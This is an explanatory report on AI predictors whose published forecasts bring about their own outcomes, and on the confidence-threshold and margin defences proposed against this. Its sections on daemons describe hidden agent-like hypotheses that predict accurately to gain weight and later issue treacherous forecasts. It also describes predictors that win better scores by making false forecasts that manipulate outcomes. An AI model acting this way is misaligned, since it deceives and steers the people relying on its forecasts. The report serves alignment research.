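# Confidence thresholds and model agreement as defences against self-fulfilling predictions by AI

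## Predictions that change what they predict

A self-fulfilling prediction is one whose publication makes the predicted outcome more likely. The classic example is a bank run. Suppose a respected forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail this month. Depositors read the announcement and withdraw their money, so the bank runs short of cash and fails. It might have survived without the announcement. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and used bank runs to illustrate it, as King and Mertens (2023) recount in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*.

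The same thing can happen with a predictor, which here means an AI system that makes predictions and learns from the outcomes. If people act on a forecast and so bring it about, the forecast counts as a success. Over many rounds, learning may come to favour self-fulfilling predictions. Researchers in AI safety have proposed two related defences, a confidence threshold and an agreement rule, which let the predictor answer only when its evidence passes a test. They designed these defences against a narrower danger, a hidden agent inside the predictor that forecasts well in order to gain influence. Whether the same tests also stop honest predictions from fulfilling themselves is a separate and harder question.

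The term "self-fulfilling" is also used for a different effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues) showed that language models trained on more text about misaligned AI behave worse. This effect comes from what a model learns from its training text and involves no forecast that alters its own outcome.

### Response functions and fixed points

Let q be the probability that a published forecast assigns to the bank's failure, and let the response function r(q) be the probability that the bank fails once people have read that forecast. For a weather forecast, the response function is flat, because a 20 per cent chance of rain stays 20 per cent whatever the forecast. For the bank, it rises with q, because a gloomier forecast leads more depositors to withdraw their money.

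A fixed point is a prediction that is correct once published, so that r(q) = q. Suppose a bank's true risk after a forecast q is published is r(q) = 0.05 + 0.6q. Publishing a forecast of 5 per cent raises the true risk to 8 per cent. Publishing the corrected figure of 8 per cent raises it to 9.8, another correction raises it to about 10.9, and the sequence settles at 12.5 per cent, where forecast and risk match. Although every correction was honest, the bank's risk is now two and a half times what it would have been under a forecast of zero.

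Fixed points and self-fulfilling predictions can come apart. The 20 per cent rain forecast is a fixed point and has no effect on the weather. The 5 per cent bank forecast was self-fulfilling, since it pushed the risk of failure up, and it was still wrong. (King and Mertens reserve the term for predictions that actually come true because somebody used them. For forecasts stated as probabilities it is handier to count any forecast that raises the chance of its outcome.)

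A self-defeating prediction makes its outcome less likely. In the summer of 2014, one forecast put Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* (Sempere, 2020) suggests that the forecast may have helped to defeat itself by serving as a "call to arms" for the international response that contained the epidemic. The forecast assumed no further intervention, so the response did not falsify it, but the case still illustrates how a prediction can prompt people to prevent what it describes.

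If r is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. Since r(0) cannot be below 0 and r(1) cannot be above 1, the curve of r must meet the line r(q) = q at some q from 0 to 1. If r has a jump, it may have no fixed point. Suppose regulators guarantee all deposits whenever the published risk exceeds 50 per cent, and the bank fails with probability 10 per cent under the guarantee and 80 per cent without it. Then any forecast up to 50 per cent is too low and any forecast above 50 per cent is too high, so no forecast is correct.

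Other curves have several fixed points, so a forecaster cannot use accuracy to choose which one to publish. Herbert Simon's 1954 analysis of election polls, which Sempere quotes, showed that a pollster can always find at least one prediction that voters will confirm and that leaves the winner unchanged. But there may be other predictions that voters will also confirm and that make the candidate win who would have lost had the pollster published nothing. Similarly, a forecast of calm and a forecast of panic at the same bank can each be correct once published.

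Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, describes a stock analyst who thinks a company's shares will stay overvalued for another month, then realises that publishing this opinion in a column would make investors sell. The analyst drops the column and searches for a fixed point, meaning a column whose prediction would come true once it was published. Maxwell argues that this search needs extra machinery that an ordinary learning algorithm lacks. Several commenters replied that a system that keeps learning from the results of its own forecasts could arrive at fixed points without searching for them.

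However a self-fulfilling prediction comes about, it looks accurate afterwards. King and Mertens trace typical cases to a "process mistake", in which people treat something as independent of their forecast when the forecast influences it. Because the prediction comes true, nothing alerts them to the mistake. Their main example is a 1968 experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked about a fifth of the pupils in a school at random and told the teachers that a test predicted remarkable gains for these children. Eight months later the chosen children had gained significantly more in IQ than their classmates, so a teacher checking the predictions would have concluded that the test worked. Later reviewers have cautioned against overstating the size of such effects.

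Sometimes a forecast changes only the measurement of an outcome. Police departments that send extra patrols to a predicted crime hotspot record more crime there, even if people in the area behave as before. A system that learns from recorded outcomes cannot distinguish this from a forecast that changed the outcome itself.

### How a predictor learns from outcomes

The two defences assume a predictor that keeps a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a candidate model of the world, or of a person, and gives a probability to everything the predictor might observe. The predictor's weights on its hypotheses are called its prior before it sees data and its posterior afterwards. Bayesian updating turns the prior into the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescaling the weights to add up to one.

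Suppose a predictor has two hypotheses about banks in trouble. Under the first, one in ten fails, and under the second, half do. The predictor gives the first hypothesis a prior probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, so its forecast that the next bank will fail is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08 + 0.10, or 18 per cent. If the bank fails, those two terms rescale to posterior probabilities of about 0.44 and 0.56, and the forecast for the following bank rises to 32 per cent.

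The calculation leaves out why the bank failed. Even if the first forecast caused the failure by frightening depositors, the predictor shifts towards the gloomier hypothesis, and its next forecast will frighten them more. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, gave a small formal model of this loop in a comment on Maxwell's essay.

Both hypotheses in the example treat the failure rate as unaffected by forecasts. If depositors do react to forecasts, both are false, and more data can only favour the one that fits better. Realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the predictor considers, is demanding. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, points out that a realistic agent can usually work only with hypotheses it is able to simulate, and that there is then no justification for assuming the real environment is among them. The assumption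 is even harder to justify when the environment contains other agents, since Alice cannot fully simulate Bob while Bob is simulating Alice. It is easier to defend when predicting a single person. Cohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, assumes only that the true model of the person has positive prior weight, and observes that a system imitating a person can be bigger than the person.

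Developers can also train or judge a predictor with a scoring rule. A common one is the Brier score, which Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, define as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: honesty scores best when the forecast does not affect the outcome. To see why, let p be the true probability and q the published one. The expected score works out as

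(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term, and it vanishes when q equals p.

Now let the forecast affect the outcome. The true probability becomes r(q), and the expected score becomes

(q − r(q))² + r(q)(1 − r(q)).

Here the choice of q changes both terms, and the second is small whenever the outcome is nearly certain either way. For the invented bank above, the correct forecast of 12.5 per cent has an expected score of about 0.109. A forecast of zero is false, since the risk under it is 5 per cent, but its expected score is only 0.05. It scores better because it calms the depositors, which makes the bank almost certain to survive and the outcome easier to predict. In this case the false forecast also helps the bank, but if the response curve reached r(1) = 1, a forecast of certain ruin would earn a perfect score of zero.

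### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Much of the discussion in AI safety goes back to "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story that the alignment researcher Abram Demski published in October 2019. It concerns a forecasting machine designed to maximise accuracy. In Sempere's account of the plot, people buy shares and vote based on the machine's forecasts, so the forecasts shape events. A predictable world also produces less prediction error than an unpredictable one, whether or not anyone would want to live in it. Demski uses George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face for ever as an example of a reliable outcome. Prediction markets have the opposite problem, since a trader can profit by betting on an unlikely event and then causing it. Late in the story, a large cluster of connections inside the machine turns out to think strategically. The learning algorithm keeps the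 cluster because it is useful, and the cluster occasionally sacrifices a little accuracy to manipulate the machine's outputs for its own purposes.

### Daemons

The strategic cluster in Demski's story is what AI safety researchers call a daemon. Christiano (2018), in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, imagines searching for an algorithm that has predicted well and finding one that pursues goals. It predicts well at first, perhaps because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, it may issue "predictions" that serve its goals and harm the user. Christiano did not know whether the problem was real, but thought the uncertainty was reason enough to worry.

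For Kosoy, the daemon is one of the predictor's hypotheses. In her comment on Maxwell's essay, she writes that some hypotheses might be "intelligent agents in their own right". Such a hypothesis gains posterior weight by predicting correctly, until one well-chosen prediction can do something irreversible in its favour. Kosoy has elsewhere called these malign hypotheses, and other writers call them treacherous hypotheses or mesa-optimizers. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2021) uses the word "daemon" when explaining her work.

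Some people use "daemon" more loosely, for any self-fulfilling tendency in a predictor, even without an agent. From here on, this report uses the word only in Kosoy's sense, to mean a hypothesis or sub-program that acts as an agent with its own goals and predicts well in order to gain influence.

The distinction determines what a defence can detect. To steer events, a daemon must normally depart at some point from what the honest hypotheses predict, and a predictor that compares its hypotheses can detect this. An honest self-fulfilling forecast need not cause any disagreement. Every hypothesis may predict that the bank will fail, and all of them may be right once the forecast is public. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the AI safety organisation LawZero, draws a similar distinction between honestly predicting what agents will do and being an agent that makes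 predictions to influence outcomes.

The two dangers can also combine. Kosoy notes that a daemon loses posterior weight if its treacherous prediction turns out false, though perhaps too late to matter. A self-fulfilling prediction would instead increase the daemon's weight.

### The two defences and what it means to abstain

Under a confidence threshold, the predictor adds up the weight of the hypotheses behind each possible answer and gives the leading answer only if it leads by more than a set margin. In a discussion beneath Cohen's post, Kosoy sets this margin at the most total weight that daemons could hold. If the lead is no larger than the margin and the surviving hypotheses still differ, the predictor abstains.

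Under an agreement rule, the predictor gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns to it, so a single hypothesis can make an action unlikely. The remaining probability is the chance that the predictor asks for help. Cohen and his co-authors designed the rule this way for a system that imitates a person.

Abstaining takes a different form in each setting. In forecasting, the predictor can withhold its prediction and watch what happens. The depositors have read no forecast, so the outcome is evidence of how the bank fares without a forecast's influence. In imitation, the predictor works out what a person would do and then does it, so abstaining means letting the person act instead. An abstention in which a person supplies the answer or chooses the action is called a query. Queries are particularly important in imitation because the predictor acts on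 its own predictions. A system that predicts the person would sell then sells, so it can find out what the person would really have done only by letting the person act.

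## How self-fulfilling predictions take hold in a learning system

A learning system can come to make self-fulfilling predictions in three ways. Feedback between forecasts and outcomes can produce them without any person or part of the system intending it. Training can select for a system that seeks out fixed points, or a daemon can steer events on purpose. Unplanned feedback requires the least sophisticated predictor, since it can affect even a system that learns a single number.

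### Unplanned feedback

Kosoy's 2019 model of this feedback has two possible outcomes, A and B. When the predictor announces A, A happens with probability 99 per cent, and when it announces B, B always happens. The predictor learns one number, the probability that A occurs in any round, and under all its hypotheses that number does not depend on what it announces.

The predictor announces an outcome rather than a probability, and it picks the outcome by sampling. If it currently gives B a 30 per cent chance, it has a 30 per cent chance of announcing B. Kosoy chose sampling because a powerful predictor would have to forecast things like the next US president's inauguration speech. No system could list a probability for every possible speech, and the single most likely speech might be quite unlike a typical one.

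Let f be the frequency with which the predictor announces B. B happens on all of those rounds and on 1 per cent of the others, so its frequency among the outcomes is

f′ = 0.01(1 − f) + f.

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives

1 − f′ = 0.99(1 − f).

B therefore happens slightly more often than the predictor announced. The predictor learns from the outcomes and raises its own frequency to f′, and B again happens more often than announced. At each step A's share shrinks by 1 per cent of its current size, so after n steps it is 0.99ⁿ times its starting value, which tends to zero. The predicted and actual frequencies match only at f = 1, when the predictor announces B every time and is always right. Kosoy's proof requires the prior to give some weight to every range of values for the probability of A. If the prior ruled out values below 30 per cent, for instance, A's share would stop falling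 there.

The proof shows where the predictor ends up but not how long it takes to get there, because each "step" in the argument lasts until the predictor has caught up with the outcomes, which can take a very long time. If the predictor starts with a uniform prior and counts all past rounds equally, each new round matters less than the one before, and in the first million rounds the probability of A falls, on average, only from 50 to about 44 per cent. If developers instead retrain the predictor on only the latest large batch of outcomes, every retraining is a full step, and the probability of A halves in 69 retrainings.

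B wins because announcing A occasionally produces B, while announcing B never produces A, and not because B is better or more natural. If announcing A also guaranteed A, the equation would be f′ = f. Any frequency would then be self-confirming, and where the predictor settled would depend on luck in the early rounds.

### Repeated retraining

Machine-learning researchers study the same loop under the name "performative prediction". *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because it judges them to be a high risk. The high rate then makes the applicant more likely to default. In the paper's framework, a developer deploys a model, people respond to it, and the developer trains the next model on the data generated by their responses. The cycle then repeats. A model is performatively stable if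 retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. This extends the idea of a fixed point from single forecasts to whole models.

Their main theorem says when retraining converges. It uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model.
- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss (the penalty for error) changes as the data or the model change.
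- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss, so a high γ means that the loss rises steeply as a model moves away from the best fit.

Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, that factor is below one, so repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

For a single probability forecast with squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, where ε is the steepest slope of the response function. In the earlier bank example, r(q) = 0.05 + 0.6q has a slope of 0.6, so each correction removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to the fixed point at 12.5 per cent. The slope in Kosoy's model is 0.99, barely below 1, so the approach to the fixed point is slow.

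Now suppose that depositors are more nervous and the response is steeper, with r(q) = 1.5q − 0.2, cut off at 0 and 1. A forecast of 40 per cent is correct, but retraining moves nearby forecasts further away from it. A developer who starts at 45 per cent will revise the forecast to 47.5, then 51.3, then 56.9, and eventually to certain failure. One who starts at 35 per cent will revise it to 32.5, then 28.8, and eventually to certain survival. Both end points are correct once published, so a small initial error determines whether the bank fails.

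If the response to a forecast jumps at some threshold, retraining may never settle. In the deposit guarantee example described earlier, regulators grant the guarantee whenever the published risk exceeds 50 per cent, so the forecast alternates forever between 10 and 80 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example and show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their three conditions is not met.

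Later work removed most of these restrictions by letting the developer choose at random among several models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, consider "no regret" learners, whose average loss over time comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in small steps that reduce its error, has this property for convex losses. They proved that a random mixture of all the models such a learner has deployed is approximately stable, however people respond to it. The data on each round came from the model in use on that round, so low regret means that no alternative would have done much better on the data the mixture produced, which is what stability requires.

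Randomising among models avoids the difficulty of finding a single stable one. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed that this problem becomes PPAD-hard once the response to predictions is strong enough, which makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. In a follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reach stable mixtures with fewer deployed models.

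Farina and Perdomo present their theorem as good news because it explains why common learning methods do not produce runaway feedback. The theorem also gives reason to worry about self-fulfilling predictions, because a competent learner that keeps training on the consequences of its own forecasts tends towards a state in which those forecasts look right, regardless of how it has changed the world. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that developers stop retraining when the updates become small enough. By then the data no longer give them reason to doubt the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare a stable point to an echo chamber for this reason.

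A stable model may even be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which each model is a number θ, deploying it produces the data point z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. If β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each round of retraining replaces θ with 0.75θ, so θ converges to zero, as the theorem guarantees. But a model's loss on the data it produces is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero.

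Checking forecasts against outcomes does not solve the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of an event whose probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50 per cent and one point below any higher forecast. A predictor that switches at random between 50 per cent and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as it forecasts. To an observer, it would seem to have no influence on events. Yet its average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this setting, while a constant forecast of zero would have an error of only 0.01.

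These results judge a model only by the error of its forecasts and leave out whether the people concerned are better off.

### Selection for fixed points

So far the predictor has reached fixed points without searching for them. Commenters on Maxwell's essay disagreed about whether training could also produce a system that searches for them. Maxwell calls current learning algorithms "dualist", meaning that they have no special model of themselves and treat data about themselves like any other data. If a share price depended on such a predictor's next forecast, the predictor would have to simulate itself to predict the price, and the simulated predictor would have to do the same. Maxwell expected it to get stuck in this regress or fall back on a rough description of itself. It could not start from its own answer because it would still be computing that answer.

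Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that training favours simple models. A network that predicts a world containing itself would hold the same information twice, once in its prediction machinery and once in its model of the world. Using one copy for both would be simpler, and would give the network the self-model that Maxwell thought would need special code. Maxwell objected that the training data rarely describe the predictor, and compared Hubinger's argument to expecting a compression program to be unusually good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger answered that the relevant simplicity is that of the trained network, and that in a language model such as GPT-2, training also produces the prediction machinery.

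They did not settle the matter. But even if Hubinger is right, a self-model would only make a search for fixed points possible, without explaining why training should reward one.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, traced the disagreement to the training data. If developers train a predictor on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, its forecasts cannot change the outcomes used to score it, so it gains nothing by searching for fixed points. If they publish its forecasts and score it on what happens next, a network that can make its forecasts come true has an advantage. Maxwell agreed that this could happen but considered it reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, and said the essay was about something else. Finnveden replied that developers could switch from the first kind of training to the second without noticing, because training on outcomes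 as they arrive looks much like training on a fixed set.

The learning algorithm matters as well. Finnveden noted that gradient descent calculates each adjustment as if the data were constant. The Brier score shows what this leaves out. For a forecast q with response r(q), the expected score given earlier simplifies to

q² − 2q·r(q) + r(q).

If r(q) is treated as a constant, the rate of change of this expression is 2(q − r(q)), which is zero exactly when the forecast is a fixed point. The true rate of change also includes the term r′(q)(1 − 2q), where r′ is the slope of the response. Gradient descent ignores this second term, while a method that tries variations and keeps the best-scoring ones responds to both terms.

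The second term suggests that trial and error need not end in a search for fixed points, though Finnveden was confident that it would. The biased coin in Perdomo and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose that a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and that each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The fixed point is 75 per cent. But the best-scoring forecast is about 83 per cent, even though heads then comes up only about 77 per cent of the time. As in the earlier bank example, the best score goes to a false forecast that makes the outcome more predictable.

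In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had systems predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so zero was the best forecast for both. But whenever a system forecast more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. A system could therefore give a bad forecast now to earn a better score later. Systems that learned by ordinary gradient descent almost never did so.

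The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed accuracy on one number to make the other predictable. The goal and the scoring stayed the same, but selection among the learners could reward later gains that gradient descent ignored.

The same behaviour can arise without selection between learners. In a second test, Krueger and colleagues based a system's reward on its present and previous actions, but designed it to maximise only its present reward, so it should have ignored the effect of its actions on later rewards. Q-learning, a simple reinforcement-learning method, nevertheless chose the action that lowered its present reward and raised its next one on 80 to 90 per cent of rounds in three of five runs. Its successive actions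 were usually the same, so it credited the present action with rewards that came from the previous one.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made predictions of users' clicks more accurate but also shifted the users' interests further. Moving learners between copies of an environment, so that they could not benefit from changes they had made, largely fixed the problem in the two small tests but did not work well in the news service. The researchers built all of these simple environments so that learners could improve their results by changing them. Still, the tests show that a developer can expose a learner to this incentive by changing only the training procedure.

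Demski thought the line between drifting into a fixed point and searching for one was blurred. He imagined a person who often asks the predictor what they will do next and tends to follow the answer if they can see how. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, and the predictor settles on the patterns that work best as suggestions. Together they reach a fixed point without either one searching for it. If the predictor learns to anticipate this process, it can predict its outcome directly, and part of the search then takes place inside the predictor.

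Maxwell had offered a prize for a clear account of how a dualist predictor could go wrong, and a commenter called Bunthut won it. In Bunthut's example, the predictor has a rough model of itself as a metal box that makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how well they protect the records, which in turn depends on the box's prediction. The predictor expects the box to give the lowest probability that would prove correct once given, since a pessimistic owner will turn to paper and need paperclips. The predictor gives that answer, and it is correct. Its belief about the box was false, but became true because the predictor acted on it, and this required no detailed self-simulation.

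In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that fixed points could arise in several ways without self-awareness. A predictor might assume that some other forecaster is always right. If it revises its picture of the future until the picture is consistent, it will adjust that forecaster's prediction to match the events, and the events to match the prediction, until they agree. A fixed point can also arise when people keep asking the same question and the predictor takes account of its last answer each time, because the answers may change until one confirms itself. Two predictors without self-awareness could also reach a fixed point by reading each other's forecasts.

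### How a daemon gains weight

Bunthut's predictor helps bring about more paperclips, although no part of it has that as a goal. A daemon does have a goal, and it can gain influence without ever predicting better than the honest predictors it competes with.

Suppose the best honest hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a thousand, a daemon starts with one in a million, and the daemon copies the honest hypothesis's predictions. Bayesian updating then multiplies both weights by the same factor on every round. The ratio between them stays the same, but both grow relative to the weights of hypotheses that predict worse. Once the data have eliminated the rest, the daemon holds about 0.1 per cent of the posterior, a thousand times its original weight. A predictor that samples its hypotheses, as Kosoy's does, will act on the daemon's prediction about once in a thousand rounds.

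The daemon can use such a round to make a prediction that serves its goal. Suppose it gives a bank a 100 per cent chance of failing, while the honest hypothesis gives 10 per cent. If the predictor publishes the daemon's forecast and the bank survives, the daemon's weight falls to zero. If depositors panic and the bank fails, the daemon's weight grows tenfold relative to the honest hypothesis and reaches about 1 per cent of the posterior. Two more successes of this kind would bring it to about half. The daemon gains weight only because the honest hypothesis did not account for the effect of publication. A hypothesis that did would also have predicted the failure, and the daemon would have gained no weight relative to it.

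Kosoy suggests a possible source of daemons. A sufficiently powerful predictor, searching widely for explanations of its data, is likely to consider simulation hypotheses, in which its universe is a simulation run by some other agent. To predict what comes next under such a hypothesis, it must work out what that agent would choose to show it. The agent could choose to match the real data until an important moment and then show something that would lead the predictor's users to act in the agent's favour. The agent need not exist in our universe or have any contact with it, because its influence comes from the predictor's reasoning about what the agent would do.

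Kosoy credits the argument to Christiano. It assumes that the predictor can work out what such agents would want it to predict. Researchers disagree about how much prior weight the predictor would give these hypotheses.

Demski describes another way hypotheses can gain weight by manipulation. Bayesian updating raises a hypothesis's weight relative to its rivals when it predicts better than they do, whether or not the whole system becomes more accurate. Suppose that each hypothesis can write messages in a diagnostic log, and that the people who read it pay most attention to the hypotheses with the most weight. A message that makes the world easier for every hypothesis to predict leaves their relative weights unchanged. But if a hypothesis prompts people to do something to which it gave a probability of 90 per cent and its rivals gave 1 per cent, its weight relative to theirs rises ninetyfold.

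Over time, hypotheses that both cause surprises and predict them would dominate the predictor. Demski compares the result to a species evolving to extinction. A gene that polluted the air for every animal but harmed its carriers slightly less could spread even as the population died out. The log is only an example, because hypotheses can compete in the same way through the predictions themselves if people act on them.

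This kind of competition does not need a daemon. When Demski writes that a hypothesis "wants" a better score, he means only that hypotheses that behave this way tend to gain weight. A hypothesis could find a successful message without planning to, although a daemon could do so more reliably. The resulting forecasts need not make the world more predictable. In Kosoy's A/B model the predictor ends up always right, but here the competition between hypotheses can make the predictor as a whole less accurate.

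Demski's argument fits a system that weighs separate hypotheses better than it fits a neural network, in which gradient descent adjusts one set of weights. He suggests that a large network may still work like a collection of smaller ones, an idea known as the lottery ticket hypothesis. Training would then mostly strengthen the parts that predict well and weaken the others. A manipulative part could survive if its good predictions outweighed its occasional bad ones, particularly if it also caused situations that the other parts predicted badly. One commenter doubted that parts of a network could compete in this way, especially during training on a fixed dataset. Demski agreed that the argument does not apply where the training data offer no opportunity for manipulation. The argument mainly concerns systems that keep learning while people use their predictions.

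## Confidence thresholds: predicting only with a safe margin

The simplest confidence threshold is a minimum probability, τ, that the developers choose in advance. The predictor estimates the probability of each outcome and announces the most likely one only if its probability is at least τ. Otherwise it announces nothing and observes the outcome.

Withholding predictions can interrupt the feedback because it lets the predictor observe outcomes that no forecast has influenced. The predictor in Kosoy's A/B model never observes such outcomes because it makes a prediction in every round. If no outcome's probability reaches the threshold τ when no prediction is made, the predictor's estimates will usually settle below τ and it will continue to withhold predictions.

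### An illustration

As an invented extension of Kosoy's model, suppose that A happens 70 per cent of the time when the predictor is silent. As before, A happens 99 per cent of the time after the predictor announces A, and never after it announces B. Without a threshold, the predictor ends up announcing B every round and being right, although A is more common when it is silent.

The predictor now has a threshold of 0.9 and a uniform prior over the probability of A. After k As in n rounds, it assigns A a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next round. This estimate starts at one half, so the predictor issues no prediction at first. In most runs the estimate then drifts towards 0.7, and the predictor never issues one.

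The danger is a chance run of As at the start. Eight in a row, which has a probability of 0.7⁸, or about 5.8 per cent, brings the estimate to 9/10. The predictor then announces A, which makes A happen 99 per cent of the time and so confirms the announcement. An early B could still pull the estimate back below 0.9 and stop the announcements, but about 91 per cent of the time this never happens.

A later streak of As could also carry the estimate over the threshold, but this raises the total chance of ever announcing A only to about 6.4 per cent. After 70 As and 30 Bs, for example, the predictor would need another 208 As in a row. The first eight outcomes could also all be B, which would lock in B for good, but the chance of that is only about 1 in 15,000.

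A higher threshold makes a false start much less likely. At τ = 0.95, the predictor needs eighteen As in a row, and the chance of that is about 0.16 per cent.

At τ = 0.65, by contrast, a single round is enough to pass the threshold, because one observation takes the estimate to 2/3. The predictor then announces whichever outcome it observed first. Three times in ten that outcome is B, and A never happens again. If the developers made the predictor observe a thousand rounds before announcing anything, its estimate would almost certainly be close to 0.7, so it would announce A and raise the frequency of A from 70 to 99 per cent.

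Extra data therefore helps only if the threshold is higher than the rate at which the outcome occurs when no prediction is made. A threshold can stop a predictor from turning a coincidence into a fact, but not from making a likely outcome nearly certain. Another drawback is that, with τ at 0.9, the predictor may estimate very accurately that A happens 70 per cent of the time and still never be allowed to report it.

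### Kosoy's margin rule

A minimum probability applies to the total, regardless of which hypotheses contribute to it. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, honest hypotheses contribute 0.87 to the probability of an outcome, and daemons contribute another 0.04. The total is 0.91, so the predictor will announce the outcome, but only because of the daemons' contribution.

In the discussion beneath *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy proposed a rule that allows for this. She was replying to Christiano's objection that daemons might force a cautious predictor to ask for help an enormous number of times.

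Kosoy offered it as a sketch, with three simplifications. The only possible answers are 0 and 1. Every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The predictor chooses the answer with more weight behind it, whereas the predictor in her A/B model sampled its answer. She expected removing these simplifications to be mostly a technical matter. Because every hypothesis is certain, a single mistake eliminates it, and a hypothesis with no mistakes keeps all of its prior weight.

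The rule rests on four safety assumptions:

- The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and the developers know δ. Before it starts, the predictor discards every hypothesis that has less weight than this.
- The prior weights of all the daemons add up to at most ε, which the developers also know.
- A predictor that uses any part of the prior containing no daemons is safe.
- If some behaviour is safe, replacing one of its answers with a query cannot make it unsafe.

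Kosoy admitted that δ and ε would be hard to determine, but thought that any alignment method would have such parameters. She found it plausible that daemon-free predictors are safe and wanted a formal justification. She also said that people should question the assumption about queries.

The assumption about daemon-free predictors covers the predictor's behaviour as a whole because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis. Earlier in the discussion, Kosoy had considered assuming only that it is safe to follow any single honest hypothesis on any single round, but she called this cheating for that reason.

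On each round, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and let p₁ be the same total for 1. The predictor then follows this rule:

- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, it answers 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, it answers 1.
- Otherwise, it queries the user.

Suppose the predictor imitates an investor, with 0 meaning holding a share and 1 meaning selling it, and ε is 0.01. If the weights are 0.503 for holding and 0.497 for selling, the lead of 0.006 could come entirely from daemons, so the predictor asks the investor. If the weights are 0.52 and 0.48, the lead of 0.04 is large enough for the predictor to hold the share without asking.

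### Why daemons cannot change the answer

Let d₀ be the weight of the daemons that predict 0 and d₁ the weight of those that predict 1. Their sum is at most ε. Without the daemons, the weights behind the two answers would be p₀ − d₀ and p₁ − d₁, so the lead of answer 0 would be

(p₀ − p₁) − d₀ + d₁.

If the predictor answered 0 because p₀ > p₁ + ε, the term in brackets is greater than ε. Subtracting d₀ lowers it by at most ε, and adding d₁ cannot lower it, so the result is still above zero. A predictor with the same honest hypotheses and no daemons would therefore also have answered 0, and that predictor is safe by assumption. The same argument works for answer 1 with the labels swapped.

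Kosoy left this step implicit, and Cohen spelled it out in reply.

The proof for a unanimous answer is different. If p₁ = 0, every surviving hypothesis predicts 0. The true hypothesis never makes a mistake, so it survives, and 0 is therefore correct. Without the rule for unanimous answers, once the surviving hypotheses had a combined weight of ε or less, no lead could exceed the margin, and the predictor would query on every round even if all its hypotheses agreed.

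An answer that wins by the margin can still be wrong, because the true hypothesis may have a weight of only 0.0001 and predict a different answer. The proof guarantees only that the daemons did not cause the mistake. The argument still has to assume that a predictor without daemons is safe even when it makes such mistakes.

It matters that the rule compares prior weights. A daemon's share of the posterior can grow, but its prior weight stays the same. A margin of ε in prior weight therefore remains large enough, but it becomes a more demanding test as hypotheses drop out. If P is the total prior weight of the survivors, the leading answer needs more than

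1/2 + ε/(2P)

of the posterior. For ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Prior weight still surviving | Posterior share needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50.5% |
| 0.1 | more than 55% |
| 0.02 | more than 75% |
| 0.0125 | more than 90% |
| 0.01 or less | 100% |

The rule thus starts as little more than a majority vote and ends up requiring unanimity. This suits a defence against daemons, which have little of the posterior probability at first but may have most of it later. It is less suited to stopping honest predictions from fulfilling themselves. In the A/B example, a threshold of 50.5 per cent would let the predictor make a prediction after one round, when a false start is most likely.

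### How many queries the rule needs

When the predictor queries, neither answer leads by more than ε, so the larger side weighs at most (P + ε)/2. The user's reply eliminates every hypothesis on one side. The surviving weight P′ therefore satisfies

P′ ≤ (P + ε)/2, or equivalently P′ − ε ≤ (P − ε)/2.

Each query at least halves the amount by which the surviving weight exceeds ε. The weight starts at 1 or less, so it is below 2ε after about log₂(1/ε) queries.

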